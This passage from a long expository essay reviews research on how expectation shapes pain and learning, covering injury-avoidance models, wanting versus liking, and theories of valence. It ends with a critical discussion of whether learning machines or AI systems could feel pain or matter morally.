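The loop slows the correction but prevents it only if the signal has no influence, which Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider implausible. An ideal learner would avoid the delay by comparing the expectation with S. Treating the combined estimate as new evidence is an error because it counts the expectation twice.

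The mistake can persist for much longer if people also learn less from evidence that contradicts the cue. To test for this *confirmation bias*, Yazdanpanah and colleagues showed 111 people ten dots before each heat stimulus and told them that the dots were earlier participants' ratings of it. The researchers had actually generated the dots at random, and set their average high or low regardless of the temperature (48, 49 or 50°C). The dots still influenced reported pain. Their influence shrank modestly over three days of testing but remained substantial.

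The average weight on expectation was 0.21, which would barely slow the traveller's learning in the table. But people changed their expectations more when the error agreed with the cue. When the dots were high, for instance, they learned more from pain that was worse than expected than from pain that was milder. The model that best fitted their ratings had separate learning rates for errors that agreed with the cue and errors that didn't.

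Suppose the signal is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6 whatever the cue, and people learn at a rate of 0.4 from errors that agree with the cue and 0.1 from errors that don't. After high cues, the expectation settles around 5.5, where the larger upward adjustments balance the smaller but more frequent downward ones. After low cues, it settles around 4.5. This gap remains however many trials people complete, even though the signal averages 5 after both cues. If the signal were exactly 5 every time, both expectations would eventually reach 5, so the false belief persists only if the signal varies.

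These results depend on what people report, and someone might simply agree with the dots. People whose pain ratings followed the dots closely also tended to follow them when rating other people's pain and their own mental effort. That could mean expectation affects all three experiences, or that some people conform more than others. The earlier experiments by Jepma and colleagues are some evidence against mere agreement, because their cues also changed bodily responses and a pattern of brain activity associated with pain.

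People can sometimes revise their first impression. In another experiment, medium heat hurt more after a cue for high pain than after a cue for low pain, and this difference grew with experience. But when the experimenters later reversed what the cues meant, both expectations and pain ratings changed. A false belief is probably easier to correct when the cue actually predicts what is coming.

### How a false attribution supplies its own evidence

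Suppose the spice caused the traveller's original pain, and digesting the plain fruit produces a signal of only 2. She counts anything above 3 as a stomach ache. With ω at 0.5, her expectation raises the signal to 5, so she remembers another painful fruit lunch. After melon, from which she expects no pain, the same signal of 2 falls to 1 and she ignores it.

Her brain would then have faulty data for every method of assigning credit described so far, and more accurate calculation wouldn't fix that. Contingency would link the fruit to pain because she notices discomfort mainly after eating it. Bayes' rule would favour the fruit model because it predicted the pain, even though the prediction had helped to produce the pain.

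She could get better evidence if her companion mixed the fruit into some of her breakfasts without telling her which ones. As long as she couldn't taste the difference, her expectations would be the same on both kinds of day, and any difference in pain would come from the fruit. Giving a painkiller covertly likewise separates the drug's effect from the effect of expecting it. The traveller can't easily run such a test alone, because she usually knows what she is eating.

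Jepma describes a more serious version in the University of Amsterdam's *expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018). A patient who expects walking to hurt after surgery may see a painless walk as a coincidence rather than a sign of recovery. A patient who expects a treatment to work may blame continued pain on a bad day. Jepma says such processes may contribute to chronic pain. Experiments that briefly heat volunteers' skin can't show how often this happens.

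### Pain errors in the midbrain

A false expectation would be easier to correct if some part of the brain tracked the difference between expected and actual pain. One candidate is the *periaqueductal grey*, a midbrain region that helps control pain. Researchers scanned people as they made 150 choices between two options, each of which sometimes led to painful heat. The chances of pain changed over time, so participants had to keep learning. They switched options on about 40 per cent of trials after pain and 6 per cent after no pain.

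If a region signals a prediction error about pain, it should respond more to pain than to no pain when the expectation is the same. Its response should get smaller as expected pain rises, whether or not the pain comes. It should also respond equally to fully expected pain and fully expected relief, since neither is a surprise. In scans from 23 people, the periaqueductal grey met all three conditions, although the effect of expectation was only just statistically significant. The ventral striatum, which often responds to reward errors, did not meet the first two.

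The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to win money. In that experiment, the ventral striatum tracked the errors, but the periaqueductal grey showed no clear response. This suggests that the brain has at least partly separate error signals for pain and reward, as Byrnes's trained predictors would need.

In a third experiment, with 50 people, the periaqueductal grey responded more to painful heat when participants expected a placebo treatment to relieve the pain. Placebos usually reduce the pain people report, so this activity doesn't seem to simply match reported pain. It might signal that the heat was worse than expected. But *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* notes that the region also sends signals that control pain, and that brain scans probably can't separate these from prediction signals. The extra activity could therefore have come from the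 brain trying to suppress the pain.

Learning that something is safe may depend on different brain areas than learning that it causes pain. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain during human pain-avoidance learning* reports that errors about received pain appeared mainly in the brainstem, cerebellum and areas involved in emotion, while errors about avoided pain appeared in the frontal and parietal cortex. So if the traveller eats the fruit for lunch and feels no pain, she might learn from this through a different system than the one she used when she learned to fear the fruit.

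### Forecasts of fullness and a racing heart

Expectation also affects how the brain represents hunger and thirst. In 2020 Yoav Livneh and colleagues reported recordings from the insula of hungry and thirsty mice. The pattern of activity gradually changed as the mice ate or drank enough to recover. But when a cue for food or water appeared, the pattern briefly shifted towards that of a satisfied mouse, before the mouse had consumed anything.

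The early fall in AgRP activity is a similar forecast, and it could mislead the brain about what ends hunger. The insula may avoid this problem because its forecast is brief. When Livneh and colleagues artificially activated hunger neurons in mice that had already eaten, the mice sought food again, but ongoing activity in their insula still indicated fullness. The brain can therefore represent the body's present state separately from both the urge to eat and the forecast of a meal.

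The same bodily signal can also have different effects in different situations. In 2023 Brian Hsueh and colleagues used light to raise the heart rates of mice to as much as 900 beats per minute. The mice became more cautious in exposed places and when seeking water carried a risk of electric shock, but not in safer settings. Silencing the back of the insula reduced this caution.

A racing heart could come from running or from danger, so the mice may have used the setting to work out the cause. If so, they were wrong, because the light caused it. The result fits interoceptive inference well, but a simpler explanation is that a fast heartbeat strengthens whatever fear the mice already have. The experiment shows that the body's signals and the setting act together, but not that the mice inferred a cause.

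### Injury as a hidden state

Avoidance can preserve a false belief even if expectation doesn't change the signal. In *Homeostasis after injury*, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) model injury as a *hidden state*, something the brain can't observe directly and has to infer. For example, a person with a recently injured back doesn't know whether it has healed. She can do something demanding, rest, test her back by bending it, or wait.

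In their simulations, the first three choices have these values.

| Action | Value if still injured | Value if healed |
|---|---|---|
| Do something demanding | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Test the injured part | −4 | 0 |

If both states are equally likely, the demanding activity is worth −150 on average and rest is worth zero. If she knew which state she was in, she could choose the right action and get 100 either way. Finding out is therefore worth some pain, which may be why people keep prodding an injury or moving a sore joint. After each test, she updates her belief using Bayes' rule until she is confident enough to act or rest.

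Mahajan and colleagues then simulated someone who had already healed but wasn't sure of it. When they raised the penalty for testing a real injury from 4 to 16, the simulated person preferred to wait. By the usual statistical measure, one test provided about as much evidence as 36 periods of waiting. She therefore believed for longer that she might be injured, and more often rested unnecessarily.

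A strong initial belief can also lead to the same mistake. If the simulated person started out almost certain that she was injured, she took longer to discover that she had healed. But if she was injured and started out thinking she was probably healthy, she had to endure more painful tests before she learned otherwise.

In the model, lasting pain is proportional to how likely the person thinks it is that she is injured. Pain could therefore continue after an injury had healed, simply because she avoided the movements that would have let her find out. This adds a calculation to an older clinical theory, the *fear-avoidance model*, in which fear of pain leads people to avoid activity and lose strength.

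Avoiding the fruit preserves the traveller's belief in the same way, except that the belief can last without her feeling any pain.

Mahajan and colleagues haven't yet fitted the model to patient data, and they chose the values in the table somewhat arbitrarily. The simulated injury also never heals or gets worse during an episode. They suggest the model may explain why people with sciatica who begin with muscle weakness sometimes recover better, since returning strength is clear evidence of healing. But they came up with this explanation after others had found the pattern. Knee ligament tears, which they propose as a test case, could provide stronger evidence.

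### Signals that expectation may not alter

A brain could escape these loops if it had signals that expectation doesn't change. For example, the innate circuits Byrnes describes can correct a forecast by overriding it, but only if the value they send back depends on the body and not on the forecast.

Some evidence suggests that such signals exist. *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain in the insula* found that the back part of the insula responded to the intensity of heat, while the front part combined expectation with prediction error. *The neural dynamics of positive and negative expectations of pain* reports that most of the brain areas it examined distinguished positive from negative expectations only after signals from the painful stimulus had arrived. In those areas, expectation seems to change how the brain processes a signal more than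 it creates one.

But expectation can affect pain signals as early as the spinal cord. Yazdanpanah and colleagues cite studies in which placebo and nocebo treatments changed responses to painful stimuli there. Nerve endings in the skin might still respond normally, but their signals pass through the spinal cord, so the brain may receive only an altered version.

The activity in the insula is more promising because the brain might be able to use it. But a scan that finds no effect of expectation could have missed a small one, and an accurate record of intensity doesn't help unless learning depends on it. In the models that best fitted people's pain ratings, learning depended on perceived pain, which expectation had already altered. So there is evidence that expectation changes some signals less than others, but not that a protected signal reliably corrects false beliefs.

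Evidence from outside the pain system can also help. A patient can see that a wound has closed or notice that she can lift more than last week. Expectation can influence these judgements too, but she is less likely to imagine lifting an extra ten kilograms than to imagine a twinge.

### What could prove the theory wrong

Inference models can fit many results because researchers often choose the reliabilities after seeing the data. Suppose someone expects a pain of 2 and receives a signal of 8. If she reports 4, a researcher can fit the model by making the expectation twice as reliable as the signal. If she reports 7, the researcher can make the signal five times as reliable as the expectation. Similarly, if the mice in the heartbeat experiment had become anxious in every setting, a modeller could have said that they gave the heartbeat more weight and the setting less.

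In *Pain*, Seymour raises a different objection, that inference theories explain how the brain might estimate what is happening to the body but not how pain directs behaviour to prevent harm. He treats pain mainly as a signal for learning and control, so the brain may turn it up or down for reasons other than belief. Someone escaping from a fire might feel little pain from a burn because escape matters more, not because her brain has concluded that the burn is mild. Seymour, with Mahajan and Dayan, has since combined the two ideas in the injury model, where beliefs guide actions, which then provide evidence.

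Experimenters can test reliability weighting by measuring the reliabilities first and using them to predict the ratings. Suppose the expectation and the signal both start with a variance of 1, so that an expectation of 2 and a signal of 8 give an estimate of 5. If experimenters make the cue less consistent, so that the variance of the expectation rises to 4, the estimate should rise to 6.8. If participants learned how inconsistent the cue was but it still influenced them as much as before, that would be evidence against the theory.

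Ratings outside the range between expectation and signal would also be a problem for the theory. If surprise made a level 8 stimulus feel like a 9 after a cue of 2, no pair of positive weights could explain it. The results from Hird and colleagues are already evidence against fixed weights, though not against every version of the theory.

In Mahajan and colleagues' model, lasting pain depends only on how likely a person thinks it is that she is injured. They would revise the model if gathering information about an injury reduced this lasting pain as well as the brief pain of the test. Lasting pain would then depend on how good or bad the person's prospects are, given what she believes.

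## What the mechanism does and does not say about feeling

When the traveller's stomach hurts, her brain can attribute the pain to the fruit, lower the fruit's value and steer her away from it the next day. A researcher could describe each step as a change in some number without mentioning that the pain hurts. The words "pleasure" and "pain" cover at least four things, which usually occur together.

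| | Sweet fruit | Stomach pain |
|---|---|---|
| Innate signal | Taste receptors respond to sugar | Nerve endings in the gut respond to irritation |
| Training effect | Her brain raises the fruit's value | Her brain lowers it |
| Motivation | She walks to the stall | She leaves the fruit on her plate |
| Felt quality | She enjoys the taste | It hurts |

Experiments and brain injuries can separate them.

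### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that the brain turns dopamine signals into the pleasure of food and other rewards. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and most other researchers believed this at the time. He also assumed that wanting something and liking it necessarily went together, until his experiments on rats changed his mind.

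How much a rat eats is a poor measure of pleasure, because a rat that wants food more may eat more without enjoying it more. Berridge therefore put tastes directly into rats' mouths and scored their facial reactions, as he and Robinson later did with the salt-starved rats. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that the rat then doesn't have to approach the food or choose to eat it. Destroying dopamine pathways or blocking dopamine receptors changes how much rats eat, but may leave their facial reactions the same. Raising dopamine increases motivation instead. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes rats with raised dopamine that ran more eagerly towards sweet food and ate more of it, although changes in dopamine don't reliably alter liking in animals or people.

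Addiction is also hard to explain if dopamine is pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that people with an addiction should then enjoy their drug more and be satisfied with less of it, which is not what happens.

Liking seems to depend on other chemical messengers, including opioids, acting in small "hotspots" in the brain. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several hotspots, including one in the nucleus accumbens, and maps another nearby where such messengers increased rats' liking reactions to sugar.

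Some evidence suggests that dopamine does affect pleasure. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor makes rats lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when the sugar is more dilute. Berridge's supporters can reply that licking is voluntary, so a rat might stop sooner because it wants the drink less. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a rat's face is a better guide to pleasure than its licking. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still made these faces after surgery had disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. The faces could therefore be an innate reaction to good and bad tastes that happens whether or not the rat feels anything. The human studies matter more here because people can describe what they enjoy.

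### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp objects from dull ones but hardly reacted when pricked, pinched or struck. This condition is called *pain asymbolia*, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage near the insula disconnects the sensory cortex from the amygdala, so that the patient feels pain without distress. Six patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988 seemed to support his explanation.

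But those patients didn't react to threatening gestures either, and five of them ignored verbal threats, as *Pain suffering and the self* recounts. A threat causes no pain sensation, so a break in the pain pathway can't fully explain their indifference. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* instead describes the patients as feeling detached from what happens to their own bodies. Griffith and Kind argued in 2024 that what these patients experience isn't pain at all.

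It is also uncertain which brain damage causes asymbolia. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the strokes in Berthier's patients often reached beyond the insula, and that no later study had found asymbolia after insula damage. The patient it describes had extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides, but still responded emotionally to pain.

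Berthier's patients also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. The damage may have affected feeling, motivation and learning separately, and six patients with large strokes aren't enough to show which loss caused which. These cases therefore don't establish that pain has to feel bad to teach anything.

In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described the opposite condition in a man who had lost the sensation of pain in his left hand after a stroke. When they applied a laser to that hand, he had a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. He couldn't say whether it was hot, sharp or anything else. A brain with only this feeling would know that something was wrong but have very little to help it find the cause.

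People can show pain behaviour without feeling pain. In 2020 Hagiwara and colleagues reported on four people with epilepsy who grimaced, twisted and screamed during seizures but felt no pain.

### Commands and values

Philosophers use "valence" for what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant, whereas Byrnes uses it for how strongly the brain favours a thought. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) compares two theories of valence in the philosophers' sense. According to *imperativism*, an unpleasant experience contains a command, roughly "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself. According to *evaluativism*, which Carruthers defends, the experience contains a rough measure of how bad something is. He likens this to seeing, without counting, that one heap of fruit is larger than another.

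His main argument has five steps:

1. Valence responds to things that helped or harmed an animal's ancestors, such as food and injury, and to learned signs of those things.
2. It guides choice and learning as it does because it carries this information.
3. A signal represents the information that explains its role.
4. Valence therefore represents adaptive value, meaning how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction.
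5. Values are enough to explain choice and learning, so there is no need to add a command.

An imperativist could accept the first four steps, hold that valence is both a measure and a command, and dispute only the fifth. Carruthers defends the fifth step by arguing that if valence were a command to do something, he would expect to find it near the brain areas that plan movement, but it appears mainly in circuits that include the orbitofrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, although the command "less of this!" should make them look away.

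Neither point is decisive. A command that doesn't specify an action might not need to be near the brain's movement areas, and someone could want to look away but be too curious to do so. Carruthers's theory is also difficult to refute, because it can always answer a counterexample by adding another judgement. For example, depression feels bad even when nothing in particular seems bad, so he suggests, plausibly, that the person judges the absence of joy to be bad.

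Attribution plays a different role in each theory. For Carruthers, once the traveller's brain has attributed her nausea to the fruit, the fruit itself seems bad to her. For the imperativist, her nausea is a command to have less nausea, and she needs her world-model to work out that avoiding the fruit will achieve this. If every decision were based on such commands, people would act only to change their own experiences. Carruthers thinks this form of hedonism could change how we see ourselves as moral agents.

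He explains wanting without liking by separating valence from urges. The brain's assessment of an object can directly produce an urge to approach it, with or without pleasure. He also accepts that valence can be unconscious, so even a correct theory of what valence represents wouldn't explain why some of it is felt.

### Byrnes's two accounts

Byrnes first tried to explain pleasant and unpleasant states through reward. In *Emotional valence vs RL reward*, he proposes that a state is unpleasant if negative reward continues while it lasts, and pleasant if positive reward does. He compares this to a video game in which a character loses health once when an enemy hits it, but keeps losing health while it stands in lava.

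This can explain why people eat a snack they know will make them unhappy. Suppose the snack brings a reward of 10, followed by −1 a minute for six minutes of regret. The total is 4, so they eat it. In September 2021 Byrnes added a note saying he no longer believed people choose actions by maximising total expected future reward. He thought the account needed changing but wasn't wildly wrong.

He later separated valence from *hedonic tone*, his term for the signal behind pleasure and displeasure. The innate circuits produce hedonic tone, and the brain combines it with the learned forecast to get valence. Suppose the person fetching a sweater has a hedonic tone of −0.4 on the stairs and a forecast of 0.8. If both have equal weight, the valence is their average, 0.2, so the person keeps climbing despite not enjoying it.

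In this account, the brain learns to want what it likes, because hedonic tone trains its forecast. A person who enjoys a massage will usually be drawn to the idea of another. Liking and wanting can still differ for a while, or if something interferes with the learning. Byrnes estimated a chance of perhaps 30 per cent that he would come to see this account as importantly wrong. Even if it is right, it identifies the brain signal that people call pleasure but does not explain why that signal feels like anything.

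### Does pain cause avoidance?

According to the "sense making sense" hypothesis, proposed in 2024, feelings explain behaviour but do not cause it. Most people would say that the pain of touching a stove makes them pull away and teaches them not to do it again. But a person can pull her hand away by reflex before she feels any pain. According to the hypothesis, her brain predicts the movement it is about to make, then infers what must be driving that movement. The pain is this inference, and it serves as the person's explanation of why she is pulling away. Hunger is likewise a mouse's explanation of why it is looking for food.

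This is also a kind of attribution. Besides attributing her pain to the fruit, the traveller's brain, according to the hypothesis, attributes her behaviour to a cause inside her.

Proponents of the mechanism cite evidence that the brain readily invents explanations. Experimenters showed a command to stand only to the right hemisphere of a patient whose two cerebral hemispheres could not communicate normally. He stood up and explained that he needed to stretch. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, hadn't seen the command. Proponents also argue that a creature that writhed without feeling pain would waste effort trying to work out why it writhed.

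That argument creates a difficulty for the hypothesis, because if feeling pain saves the creature effort, it changes what the creature does next and so is a cause of behaviour. Natural selection would not have favoured a feeling that changed nothing. *The social origins of consciousness* recounts William James's related point that if feelings had no effects, it would be strange that harmful things such as burns usually hurt and useful ones such as breathing don't. The reflex is also the easiest case for the hypothesis. It shows that pain needn't cause the first withdrawal, but pain may still help keep someone away from the stove the next day.

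Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, agree that withdrawal needs no feeling. They also argue that motivation, later aversion and credit assignment need only information. For example, a self-driving car could learn to avoid danger from a reward function without feeling anything. But they think felt pain does affect behaviour, so they look for another function it could serve.

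They picture the brain's possible plans as bidders competing for control of the body. Each plan has an account that reflects how much confidence it has earned, and pain is a price every plan must pay to take part. Suppose someone is reaching into a bramble for blackberries. The plan to keep reaching has 10 units, a plan to push through another gap has 3, and the thorns set the price at 4, so only the first plan can pay. If the berries turn out to be worth it, that plan's account grows, and it will be more likely to win next time.

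The idea comes from biology, where a signal that takes a lot of resources to produce can be more trustworthy because it is hard to fake. A peacock in poor condition can't sustain a huge tail. Kolodny and colleagues predict that loops connecting the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus keep a record of each plan's confidence, separate from its reward, and that pain reduces this confidence. Finding such a record would be evidence for the bidding system.

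Finding this mechanism in the brain would not show that the bidding has to hurt. A computer can subtract 4 from an account without any apparent feeling. Kolodny and colleagues raise this objection and reply that pain is the deduction itself. But someone could equally claim that pain is the assignment of blame, an explanation they had rejected because assigning blame requires only information. They also accept that felt pain may work no better than a hardwired penalty, and suggest that it may have evolved by chance and then become difficult to replace.

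*The value of consciousness* proposes that experience evolved for a more direct function, to signal to an animal roughly how good or bad its state is. This fits James's observation. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in *Phenomenal consciousness*, wrote that as far as anyone knows, our minds could do everything they do just as well without being conscious.

### A learner that may feel nothing

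A machine could predict which foods would damage it, revise its predictions after errors, and avoid the harmful ones. By Fodor's reasoning, this would not show whether the machine felt pain when damaged.

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that the mechanism would settle whether a learner feels. A learner has to judge whether an outcome was better or worse relative to its goals. Felt valence, or how good or bad an experience feels, has the same structure, since it is also positive or negative, varies in strength and relates to goals. Berg concludes that the judgment and the feeling are the same thing, just as heat turned out to be the motion of molecules. A thermostat compares temperatures but doesn't learn, so on his view it feels nothing.

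Prediction errors seem to influence feelings. Berg cites research with more than 18,000 people in which momentary happiness varied with recent expectations and prediction errors. But an influence on a feeling needn't be the feeling itself, since fully expected pain still hurts even though its prediction error is zero.

Berg answers that a learner in this position still feels bad because the outcome is bad for its goal. This answer separates the feeling from the temporal-difference error, which he had offered as an example of the evaluation that drives learning.

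He also argues, correctly, that backpropagation needs signed information. But the signs indicate only which way to change each connection, not whether things are going well. For example, after one mistake, a network may need to strengthen one connection and weaken another.

People can also learn without apparent feeling. Carruthers cites studies in which people came to like or dislike things without being conscious of the stimuli that taught them. Berg could reply that these people had feelings they couldn't report, since he distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it. But that reply would make his theory much harder to test. One test he proposes is to disable the parts of AI systems that calculate errors and see whether the systems stop giving coherent reports of feelings. A system trained on human writing could also produce such reports without having the feelings.

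We can't tell what training is like for an AI system, if it is like anything, from the name or sign of its *loss*, the measure of error that training usually reduces. Subtracting 1,000 from every loss would make the numbers negative, as if they were gains, but leave the training exactly the same. The fact that training usually reduces a loss therefore doesn't support Berg's inference that training may involve billions of mostly negative experiences.

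Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of what else it would need for its experiences to feel good or bad. Berg answers both questions together. Butlin thinks the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad is arguably enough for a being to matter morally, and may be necessary.

Brian Tomasik argues in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) that even simple learning programs matter morally, though only to a very small degree. This is easiest to accept if sentience comes in degrees, but he thinks people who see it as all or nothing should still allow some chance that these programs matter. We can't calculate that chance from a prediction error alone.

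Behaviour is another possible guide to feeling. In *Could a robot feel pain?*, Sharkey (2024) discusses John Danaher's view that we should assume a robot has moral status if it behaves like an animal that has it. The people who screamed during painless seizures show that behaviour can mislead, although they could at least say afterwards that it hadn't hurt.
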